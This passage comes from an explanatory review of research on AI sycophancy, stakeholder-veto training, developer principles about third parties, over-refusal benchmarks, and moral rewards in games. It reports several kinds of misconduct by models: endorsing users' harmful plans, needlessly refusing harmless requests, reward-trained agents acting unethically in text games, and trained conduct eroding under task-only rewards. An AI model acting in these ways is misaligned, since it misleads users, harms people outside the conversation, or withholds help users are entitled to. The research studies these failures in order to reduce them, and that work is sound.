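2. The learning copy writes ten replies. Some answer the message normally, some take a stakeholder's perspective, and some respond to a retelling from another person's point of view. Models tend to endorse the user by default, so ordinary replies alone might include no criticism to learn from.
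3. The frozen copy classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then plays the three stakeholders and the user in turn, and decides whether each of them would veto that stance.
4. The procedure pairs replies that all four accept with replies that at least one of them vetoes, and labels the accepted ones as better.
5. The learning copy trains on these pairs.

The main experiments repeat the whole cycle three times.

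In the paper's example, a busy researcher asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews. The frozen model proposes ten stakeholders, including the researcher's parents and adviser. It keeps the submitting authors, the area chair (who oversees the reviewing) and the researcher's partner. The researcher may like a reply that recommends self-care, but the authors and the area chair veto it. All four might accept a reply that asks whether the researcher owes it to colleagues to read their work.

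Vetoes protect people who would lose a vote. Suppose the user who wants to send her sister an angry message has a partner and a best friend who both take her side. In a vote on the reply that polishes the message, they and the user would outvote the sister three to one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to avoid this "tyranny of the majority", so PlurPO treats other people's objections as a limit on what the model may say to the user. The sister's objection alone is enough to reject the reply, and the user's would be too.

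The drawback is that a mild objection blocks a reply just as a serious one does, even if it comes from someone who deserves little say. If a user wants to leave a violent partner, the simulated partner may veto every reply that supports her. If the simulated user also vetoes every reply that pushes back, no reply survives and the model learns nothing from the message. The method also does not teach tact, because the vetoes depend only on a reply's stance, and kind and cruel criticism get the same verdict.

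The training step uses a variant of DPO. Let w be an accepted reply, l a vetoed one, and |w| the length of w. Training adjusts the model π to minimise

−log σ(β · log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β · log[π(l) / π_ref(l)]) − (α / |w|) · log π(w).

The first part is ordinary DPO. The second part makes the accepted reply more probable in its own right, and α sets how much this counts. On a separate sample of advice questions, where people's endorsement rate was 52.7%, the trained model's rate was 80.2% with α at 0, 57.3% with α at 0.5 (the value the researchers chose), and 33.2% with α at 0.8.

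### Results against the targets

The tests use the advice questions, harmful statements and Reddit posts from the *Science* study, along with ELEPHANT's pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. The table shows averages over four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Phi, Llama and Granite families. The target is zero in every row.

| | Before training | After PlurPO |
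|---|---|---|
| Endorsement rate for harmful plans | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Posters cleared although Reddit had blamed them | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Conflicts in which the model cleared both sides | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap between the model's and people's endorsement rates on general advice, in percentage points | 17.8 | 8.0 |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from Qwen3 8B, the model for which the researchers had originally tuned the method. Its endorsement rate fell from 82.6% to 48.6%, compared with 49.6% for people, so its gap shrank from 33 points to 1. Judging from the averages, the mean gap of the other three models fell only from about 13 points to about 10. Granite had already matched people's rate before training, so it had no gap to close.

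Endorsement rates exclude replies without a clear stance, and PlurPO changed how often the model took one. The next table converts Qwen3 8B's rates into numbers of replies, out of about 1,000 per row.

| | Explicitly endorsed the user | Explicitly criticised the user |
|---|---|---|
| General advice, before training | 95 | 20 |
| General advice, after PlurPO | 137 | 145 |
| General advice, people's answers | 190 | 193 |
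| Harmful plans, before training | 80 | 73 |
| Harmful plans, after PlurPO | 24 | 831 |

When users asked for general advice, the trained model endorsed them more often than it had before training. It also criticised them seven times as often, so its endorsement rate, which measures endorsements relative to criticisms, fell. When users described harmful plans, the model had rarely commented on them before training, but afterwards it objected in more than four-fifths of its replies.

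Simpler methods did not have the same effect on Qwen3 8B:

| | Endorsement rate, general advice (people: 49.6%) | Endorsement rate, harmful plans (target: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to consider the people affected | 68.1% | 12.7% |
| Training on the replies that the model itself prefers | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| Training to take the same stance as human answers | 89.4% | 8.4% |
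| PlurPO | 48.6% | 2.8% |

The version in the third row matched PlurPO except that the model picked the better reply in random pairs, without playing any stakeholders. That model became slightly more sycophantic, so the vetoes seem to be necessary.

In a sample from the first cycle, at least one of the simulated people vetoed 85% of the replies that endorsed the user and 84% of those that challenged the user. They did not simply approve of all criticism, so their vetoes must have depended on the situation as well as the reply's stance.

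The simulation takes a lot of computation. With ten replies and four judges per message, 1,000 training messages require 40,000 veto decisions per cycle, or 120,000 over three cycles. The researchers therefore tried reusing the pairs from Qwen3 8B to train Qwen3 32B, a model four times the size. This made the larger model less sycophantic on all four datasets than any of the alternatives they tested. A developer might be able to run the simulation once on a small model and use the resulting pairs to train a larger one, although the study tried this only within the Qwen family.

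### When the model criticises too much

On the Reddit posts, PlurPO also made Qwen3 8B more likely to blame people whom the forum had cleared. The model still did better than every alternative on a combined measure of both kinds of mistake. On the two-sided conflicts, it wrongly blamed both parties about as often as it wrongly cleared both.

The method includes no way to determine when the model has become critical enough. Qwen3 8B's endorsement rate on general advice was 83.4% after one cycle, 70.1% after two and 45.0% after three, and it would probably have kept falling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare this to other cases in which optimising too hard for a stand-in goal misses the real one. They had tuned the settings to match people's endorsement rate on a separate set of advice questions, which partly explains the near-perfect match on general advice. The other three datasets are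 a fairer test because the researchers reused the settings there without adjusting them.

When Llama 3.1 8B played the stakeholders with the settings used for Qwen, the stakeholders vetoed every reply, leaving nothing to train on. The researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, further adapt the prompts and settings for each of the other models. Its instructions allowed it to drop the user's veto if that veto blocked nearly every critical reply, which would remove the user's protection against unfair criticism.

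The researchers also trained a separate model for each dataset. A model trained only on harmful plans can do well by objecting to almost everything, but an assistant in daily use gets a mix of harmful plans and innocent questions. The study did not test whether one model could handle all four kinds of message.

Users may also get different verdicts on the same story. When the trained Qwen3 8B answered each Reddit post ten times, pairs of its answers to the same post agreed on the verdict 76% of the time, compared with 55% for random verdicts. The model also sometimes replied as if it were a character in the user's story and described its own hurt feelings. This happened in 26.7% of replies to harmful plans before an extra round of training and 4.9% after.

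### Why neutrality did not help

A developer might prefer an assistant that takes no side. To test this, the team trained a version of Qwen3 8B with DPO to give neutral replies. The judge model, gpt-5-mini, classified 96% of the trained model's answers to harmful plans as neutral.

The neutral model nevertheless accepted users' descriptions of events and validated their emotions significantly more often than the PlurPO model. One user wrote that he did not really love his girlfriend and had cheated on her the previous weekend. The neutral model's reply said his feelings were valid and the episode did not define his worth, but did not address the cheating. The PlurPO model's reply called cheating a betrayal of trust and told him to talk to her honestly.

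A reply can thus be neutral about an action and still comfort the person who did it. Such a reply doesn't help the girlfriend if her boyfriend takes it as approval, as participants in the *Science* study often did. People also rarely give neutral advice; only 9.5% of their answers to the general questions were neutral.

### From better replies to better outcomes

Nobody in the study received the advice, which is the biggest gap in this evidence. A language model judged the replies, so the results cannot show whether users would follow the advice, apologise or treat anyone better. The *Science* study offers some hope because critical replies led more people to admit fault, but only in letters they never sent. In real life, a user who dislikes the criticism can ignore it, retell the story until the model agrees, or switch to another assistant.

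To test the method directly, researchers would give people with current conflicts either the original or the trained model, then ask them some weeks later what they did. They would also have to ask the other person in each conflict, whose interests the method is meant to protect.

The simulated stakeholders could be poor substitutes for real ones because the model has only the user's account of them. If the real sister missed the birthday because she was in hospital, and the user does not know this, no veto can mention it. The model fills such gaps with guesses, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge may contain stereotypes or cultural biases. For instance, it might train on objections that assume a mother-in-law always wants to interfere, or that parents from a certain country expect obedience.

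The study tested whether the results changed when a more capable model played the stakeholders. GPT-5.5 produced almost the same results as Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek-V4 consistently produced the worst, so the choice of model matters. However, the study did not compare simulated vetoes with the objections of real people, and closeness to the targets does not prove that the simulated people were realistic.

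The targets come from particular groups of people. Reddit users set the verdicts on the conflicts, and the researchers note that these users' norms do not represent all cultures. Isley and colleagues found that even Americans sometimes disagree with Reddit's verdicts. Some of the 34.1% of posters whom PlurPO models still cleared may therefore have deserved to be cleared, and a model that reached the target of zero would probably be too harsh. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim only to have reduced sycophancy relative to these targets, and leave open which reply would be best for the user.

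### Written principles about third parties

Developers can also write a document describing how a model should treat people outside the conversation and use it in training. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, separates people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should consider. The user belongs to both groups, but the user's sister belongs only to the second, so Claude should consider her interests without taking instructions from her. The document compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

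The constitution lists considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm should get, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, and whether they consented. Harm that Claude causes directly generally counts for more than harm that someone else chooses to do with its help.

These considerations conflict in the case of the angry message. The sister has not consented to being hurt, and a family rift can be hard to repair. But the harm affects few people, the user asked for the help, and the user decides whether to send the message. Claude could reasonably polish it and warn the user that it may backfire, since the constitution allows Claude to comply with a request while voicing concerns. PlurPO would reject the same reply if the simulated sister vetoed it.

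The constitution tells Claude not to be sycophantic, but also not to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and it never treats an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. It assigns these concerns no numerical weights and leaves the balance to Claude's judgement.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explained that its own goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want models to pursue this goal on their own initiative. It wants them instead to follow an order of authority among the Spec, OpenAI, developers and users.

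The current Model Spec, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of them directly concern third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

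*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The passage says the model can point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. The model is meant to speak up because the sender might regret the email. That reason doesn't apply to a sender who would never regret it, however much it hurts the recipient, although the value of care might still give the model a reason to speak up.

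Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also noticed that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects now has a lower level of authority, so users can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

Written principles do not guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, points out that the sycophantic GPT-4o update broke OpenAI's Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec and is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Askell and Carlsmith also concede that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

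None of this isolates the effect of the passages about third parties. A developer could measure it by training two copies of a model, one with those passages and one without, and comparing how they handle the same family quarrels.

### Rewards with adjustable weights

A principle such as "consider third parties" leaves open how much their interests should count. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, published in September, turned Claude's constitution into a reward that makes such choices visible. Claude Opus 4.7 helped them divide the document into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty, facilitating harmful acts or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used the 89 that mattered most in their experiments. The reward for a reply y to a prompt x is a weighted sum,

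r(x, y) = w₁ · s₁(x, y) + w₂ · s₂(x, y) + … + w₈₉ · s₈₉(x, y),

where each s is a language model's score for one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. To find starting weights, the team asked a model to rank replies in line with the constitution, then fitted the weights to its rankings. A developer can then change one weight and leave the rest alone.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weights fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings rewarded it. The weight on sycophancy was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A model given a principle can therefore still make judgements that reward the opposite. This would be much harder to notice in an ordinary reward model, which produces only a total score.

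The researchers then penalized sycophancy in the reward. For each prompt, they picked the candidate reply with the highest reward and fine-tuned each model to imitate it. To measure the effect, they asked each model to rate the same text twice, once for a user who liked it and once for a user who did not. A larger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments. Some of the difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

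This kind of sycophancy concerns opinions about a text, and the study did not test how models handle family quarrels or other people's interests. Its experiment on harmful requests is closer to those cases. When the researchers increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more harmful. A developer can set this reward higher or lower, but somebody has to decide how much harm to accept for a given amount of help.

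A veto from the sister blocks a reply however much it would benefit the user, whereas a weighted penalty lets a large enough benefit outweigh her objection. In an invented example, polishing the angry message scores 1.0 for fulfilling the request and 0.6 for harm to the sister, while asking what the user hopes to achieve scores 0.4 and 0.1. If fulfilment has a weight of 1 and harm has a penalty of w, the rewards are 1 − 0.6w and 0.4 − 0.1w, so asking earns the higher reward only when w is above 1.2. Weights suit cases where some harm to others is acceptable, such as helping a user end a relationship kindly.

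Separate criteria may also limit the influence of stereotypes. Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to the preference data for a job recommendation task. Models trained with ordinary reward models increasingly recommended jobs that matched gender stereotypes, while those trained with the weighted criteria changed little. One reason is that the discrimination criterion measures whether a reply treats men and women differently, but not which of them benefits, so biased data cannot easily turn it into a preference for stereotypes. Nobody has tested this safeguard on simulated relatives, such as sisters or mothers-in-law.

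The method controls only what its criteria cover. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training pressure may shift to behaviour the criteria omit, and they tested only a few of the weights. They also selected from fixed sets of replies, which gives a model fewer chances to exploit flaws in the scoring than reinforcement learning would. A developer who heavily penalised harm to third parties but not needless criticism could end up with an assistant that scolds users who have done nothing wrong.

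## Training on outcomes in risky requests and cooperation games

A model that has learned to consider consequences in one setting may not do so in another. Hindsight training on shopping advice produced only small gains on unseen tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested stakeholder vetoes with a separate model trained for each kind of message. Experiments with risky requests and simple games test more directly whether such training carries over to new settings.

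### Alarming words and harmful outcomes

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training teaches models to react to alarming words instead of likely outcomes. They call this fault consequence-blindness and think it arises because training usually labels or scores only the request and the final decision, without spelling out what would happen if the model complied.

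The paper sorts requests by how dangerous the wording sounds and by whether an answer would do harm. In the table, the "kill" example comes from the paper and the other three are invented.

| | An answer would be harmless | An answer would be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent wording | How do I stop a Python process? | A friendly request for a stranger's home address and daily routine |
| Alarming wording | How do I kill a Python process? | The same request from someone who says they want revenge |

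A model that judges requests by their wording gets the two mismatched cases wrong. It refuses to help the programmer stop a program and gives the friendly stranger the address.

The team's benchmark, CB-Bench, has 150 groups of four requests. Each group contains one harmful and one harmless question, and each question appears once with an innocent background sentence and once with a suspicious one. The first measure is how often a model answers the harmful question when the background is innocent, among groups where it refuses that question when the background is suspicious. The second is how often it refuses the harmless question when the background is suspicious, among groups where it answers that question when the background is innocent.

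Most of the 12 open models tested did well at either refusing harmful questions or answering harmless ones, but badly at the other. Llama 3 8B answered 18% of the harmful questions and refused 65% of the harmless ones, while Gemma 3 12B answered 69% of the harmful questions and refused 18% of the harmless ones. Wu and colleagues report that models trained to reason at length do worse, mainly because they refuse more. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did refuse more harmless questions than the ordinary version (57% versus 38%), but this explanation doesn't fit the three DeepSeek reasoning models, which refused less than 10% of the harmless questions and answered most of the harmful ones.

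The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on CS-Chain-4k, a set of 4,000 requests with answers that include reasoning about consequences before the decision. A larger model wrote the answers. About 60% of the requests are harmful, and the rest sound alarming but are harmless. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the same requests with general safety reasoning in the answers, and with the reasoning removed.

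| | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before training | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5, answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5, general safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5, consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| Mistral, before training | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Mistral, answers without reasoning | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| Mistral, general safety reasoning | 24.6% | 52.9% |
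| Mistral, consequence reasoning | 20.0% | 51.3% |

Consequence reasoning cut harmful answers by more than two-thirds on requests from outside the training set, but needless refusals doubled for Qwen and tripled for Mistral. According to the paper's abstract, the training reduces such refusals, but on this benchmark that is true only compared with the other two kinds of training. On XSTest, a separate test of harmless requests with sensitive words, Qwen answered more often after training (70.6%, up from 65.6%) and Mistral less often (67.9%, down from 70.7%).

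Reasoning about consequences also added little to general safety reasoning. It lowered needless refusals by less than two percentage points, or about three requests in a benchmark of 150 groups, so most of the change seems to come from safety fine-tuning in general. The training set contained no ordinary requests, which may have made the models too cautious.

Models may already have the information they need to judge outcomes. Wu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate requests the model should answer from those it should refuse. The training requests all had matching wording and outcomes, so the probe could have learned to detect either one. On mismatched requests, it identified the outcome almost perfectly from the model's middle layers, but less well from the later layers, which are closer to the reply. A model can represent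 a likely harm without acting on it, much as Wei's prosecutors could identify fabrications and still use them.

The benchmark defines consequences narrowly, because the question alone determines whether an answer counts as harmful. In many of the "harmless" cases, a user admits or plans wrongdoing and then asks what the law says about it. Refusing may be unhelpful, but a person who hears such a plan has good reason to respond to it. After training, the Qwen model's decisions also depended more on the question and less on the background. That could be a disadvantage with personal advice. When a user asks "Should I send this message?", the message may be harmless or cruel depending on the background, such as why the user's sister missed the birthday.

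### Putting the other player into the reward

In these experiments, the models imitated written reasoning, and no reward depended on what happened to anyone. Games make it possible to base a reward on what happens to the players, because every player gets a score.

An early benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, used text-adventure games to measure harm that the reward left out. Pan (2026) reprints this work in his dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*. The player chooses actions and earns points for achievements. Labels on 572,322 scenes record how well off everyone affected is and whether the player has crossed an ethical line, but they do not change the points. Agents trained to maximise points behaved less morally, and with less concern for others' well-being, than an agent that chose actions at random.

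The researchers picked the 30 test games because reward-trained agents behaved badly in them, so the result shows what can happen but not how often. Simple measures helped. In one game, a language-model agent instructed to behave ethically recognised which action would earn the achievement "Kill Renfrew" and chose a different one.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) changed the reward itself. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the points in their version.

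| Other player's move | Model's move | Model's points | Other player's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does if the reward is the model's own points, but cooperating earns two more if the reward is the sum of both players' points. Cooperating can also earn more when the other player's points are only partly counted. If they are multiplied by a weight k, cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 + 3k > 4, and against a defector when 4k > 1 + k. Both conditions reduce to k > 1/3, so a model should cooperate once the other player's points count for more than a third as much as its own.

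Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with several rewards. One was the model's own points, and another, which they call utilitarian, was the sum of both players' points. A third deducted 3 points for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game.

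The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect, which scores poorly over many rounds against tit-for-tat. If the opponent starts by cooperating, ten rounds of defection earn 4 + 9 × 1 = 13 points, whereas ten rounds of cooperation earn 30. The model probably learned to defect anyway because training rewarded each move for its immediate points, just as ordinary preference training rewards an answer before anyone acts on it.

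The model trained on the sum learned to cooperate. The model trained on the rule almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators. It also learned to cooperate in general, although the rule allowed it to defect against a defector. When the team trained a model on its own points for 500 rounds of updates and then on a moral reward for another 500, the model partly unlearned its selfish strategy.

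### What carried over to unseen games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that moved at random. The model trained on the rule still followed it, almost never defecting against a cooperator in any game.

The utilitarian reward carried over less well. The model trained on it nearly always cooperated, whatever the opponent had done and whatever the payoffs were. This hurt both players in a game called Defective Coordination, where defecting can produce the best joint result. Suppose, to use invented figures, that both players get 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and 0 if their moves differ. Against an opponent that moves at random, defecting produces a joint total of 4 points on average (0.5 × 8), and cooperating produces 1 (0.5 × 2). A model that had learned to maximise the joint total would defect, but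 this one seems to have learned to cooperate, the move that maximised the total in the prisoner's dilemma.

Training also made the models' choices depend on the particular words used for the actions. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models behaved differently because they could not reason with the meanings reversed. When the prompt mentioned a game or another player's move but gave no payoffs, they still tended to choose between the words as they had in training. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too alike to prove that the models had learned a general moral principle.

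Later results suggest that the choice of training game matters. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments, but only when the training used repeated public goods games. In a public goods game, players put points into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. With four players and a pot that grows by 60%, each point put in returns 0.4 points to every player, including the contributor. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 points, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

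Training on two-player games in which the players can reward or punish each other, a family that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not have this effect. The game's complexity also had to suit the model's ability. The 35% is the best case, so the typical benefit may be much smaller, but it is the strongest sign here that a reward covering other players can change behaviour outside the training games.

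Models without such training are an uncertain baseline. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated excessively in economic games and responded little to incentives. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), by contrast, found that models often abandon moral behaviour when it lowers their payoff. A high rate of cooperation in one game is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing effects on others. A more informative test is to change those effects and see whether the model's choice changes too.

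Tennant and colleagues point out that using the sum of both players' payoffs as a reward is difficult in practice because the trainer has to know or estimate each payoff. A rule about the other player's last move requires much less information. In a family quarrel, nobody supplies the sister's payoff, so a developer would have to estimate it or use rules instead.

### Acting as if approval mattered

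A model can help people out of habit or because it responds to what happens to them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, November 2026) offers a way to tell these apart. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened. This definition makes no claim about feelings. By this standard, the Gemma model that always cooperated had no stake in the joint payoff, because changing the payoffs did not change its moves.

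Anagnou and Salge base their argument about fine-tuning on the fact that language models have no biological needs. A dog that learns to sit for a treat already wants the treat, but in RLHF the developer supplies both the reward and the model's only reason to pursue it. After training, when the reward is gone, the model still acts as though pleasing the user mattered to it, without the wish to fit in or the fear of rejection that usually drives such behaviour in people. They call this an emulated stake.

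Pre-training can leave emulated stakes too, because the text includes examples of how people behave when they want to be accepted. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a model saw several simulated participants give the same wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly on its own. It often switched to their answer. Bito and colleagues had six models vote on questions with no correct answer. Five of them conformed more when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the other voters were colleagues they would keep working with. This suggests that they were responding to how others might react, and not only to the possibility that others knew better.

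This is better evidence for stakes from pre-training than for stakes from fine-tuning. In Zhu's experiment, instruction tuning reduced conformity, sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Anagnou and Salge also claim that fine-tuning leaves a stake in pleasing users, but for this they rely mainly on earlier work that names RLHF as one cause of sycophancy. In the stage-by-stage tests of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, social sycophancy increased more during supervised fine-tuning. This is compatible with their idea, since imitation could also leave an emulated stake, but a reward that shapes the model and then disappears would explain less of the sycophancy.

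Researchers could use this definition to test whether a model has a stake in the user's approval. They could give it the user's angry message to her sister and vary only how the user is said to take criticism. If the model polished the message equally often for a user who welcomes criticism and one who threatens to leave, that would be evidence of a fixed habit of compliance rather than a stake in her approval. They could then keep the user the same and vary how badly the message would hurt her sister. A model that became more cautious when the user was touchy, but not when the sister was vulnerable, would be sensitive to approval rather than to the social effects of its advice.

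Anagnou and Salge propose comparing models before and after fine-tuning to learn where a stake comes from. They also want researchers to measure models' behaviour rather than their statements, because a model can apologise and promise to change without changing. If harsher sanctions altered only the apology, the sanctions would not be acting on a stake.

The definition is so broad that a thermostat has a stake in the temperature of a room. Showing that a model has some stake is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to ask which changes the model responds to. The argument also doesn't rule out teaching a model to consider other people. If fine-tuning can make a model act as though the user's approval matters, it might also make it act as though the sister's welfare matters.

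### Whether good conduct survives later training

A model could lose behavior it learned from people when later training rewards only completed tasks. OLMo 3, for example, agreed more with users' political opinions after its final training stage, which used checkable rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 20 November 2026) presents a mathematical model of how long behavior learned from people lasts.

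In their model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only copies that choose the rewarded action are copied again. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. A single copy succeeds most often by always choosing the task, but if every copy does so, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards following the rule.

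The agent learns these frequencies by counting. Suppose people have rewarded the rule h times in some situation and never rewarded the task. The agent then enters a sandbox, a training environment that rewards the task every time. If it starts with no preference, its probability of breaking the rule after n sandbox examples is

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n).

This reaches one half when n equals h, so undoing 100 lessons from people takes 100 contrary ones. The first violation comes much sooner because the chances accumulate across examples. With h = 100, the probability of a violation is only 1 in 102 at the first example, but it rises with each one. The table assumes that an evaluator checks one decision per example.

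| Lessons from people | Sandbox examples until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Sandbox examples until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any number, for an agent that forgets | at most 7 | at most 5 |

With 100 times as many lessons, the first violation takes only about nine times as long to occur. Running many copies shortens this delay. With 100 lessons and 100 copies, the probability that at least one copy breaks the rule at the first sandbox example is 1 − (101/102)^100, or about 63%.

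The agent in the last row moves a tenth of the way towards each new example, so the effect of earlier examples fades no matter how many there were. The main uncertainty is which row best describes a language model. Ordinary fine-tuning does not track the number of past examples, which suggests the last row, but a large network may store what it has learned in ways that later training barely changes.

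Brennan and colleagues tested small neural networks that had trained on about 139 examples per situation from a simulated human environment before entering the sandbox. One network predicted which action the environment would reward and kept training on its whole history. After about 21 sandbox examples per situation, it broke the rule 12% of the time, close to the formula's prediction. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox examples per situation.

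The first network kept training on its lessons in the sandbox rather than only retaining them. Developers can do the same by mixing old data into new training, but this may not work. Mixing in safety examples did little to prevent harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulation, although those examples were general rather than about the same situations.

The paper proposes an experiment on an open-weight language model. Each task would pair a goal with a rule of conduct, and the researchers would vary the value of the goal and the importance of the rule separately. One phase of training would be based on human evaluations of the model's actions, and the other would reward only completed tasks. The researchers would run the phases in both orders, vary their length, and compare training with and without old examples. They would also compare reinforcement learning with training the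 model to predict the rewarded action.

The clearest evidence against the idea that deeper learning from people protects conduct would be if the same number of task-only examples undid the conduct after 10,000 lessons as after 100. It would also count against the idea if retaining old examples made no difference. The researchers would also raise the value of the task beyond anything in training. If violations rose with it, the model would be behaving as though it traded tasks against rules at a fixed rate, so that a valuable enough task could outweigh any rule.

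Even if conduct did persist, it might not be good. Brennan and colleagues stress that their agent learns whatever its environment rewards, which may differ from what people ought to value. An agent that perfectly matched the raters in the earlier invented example would polish the angry message 73% of the time. The more such ratings it had learned from, the longer it would take to teach it to stop. The agent also has only two options in the model, so it cannot ask the user what she hopes will happen after her sister reads the message.
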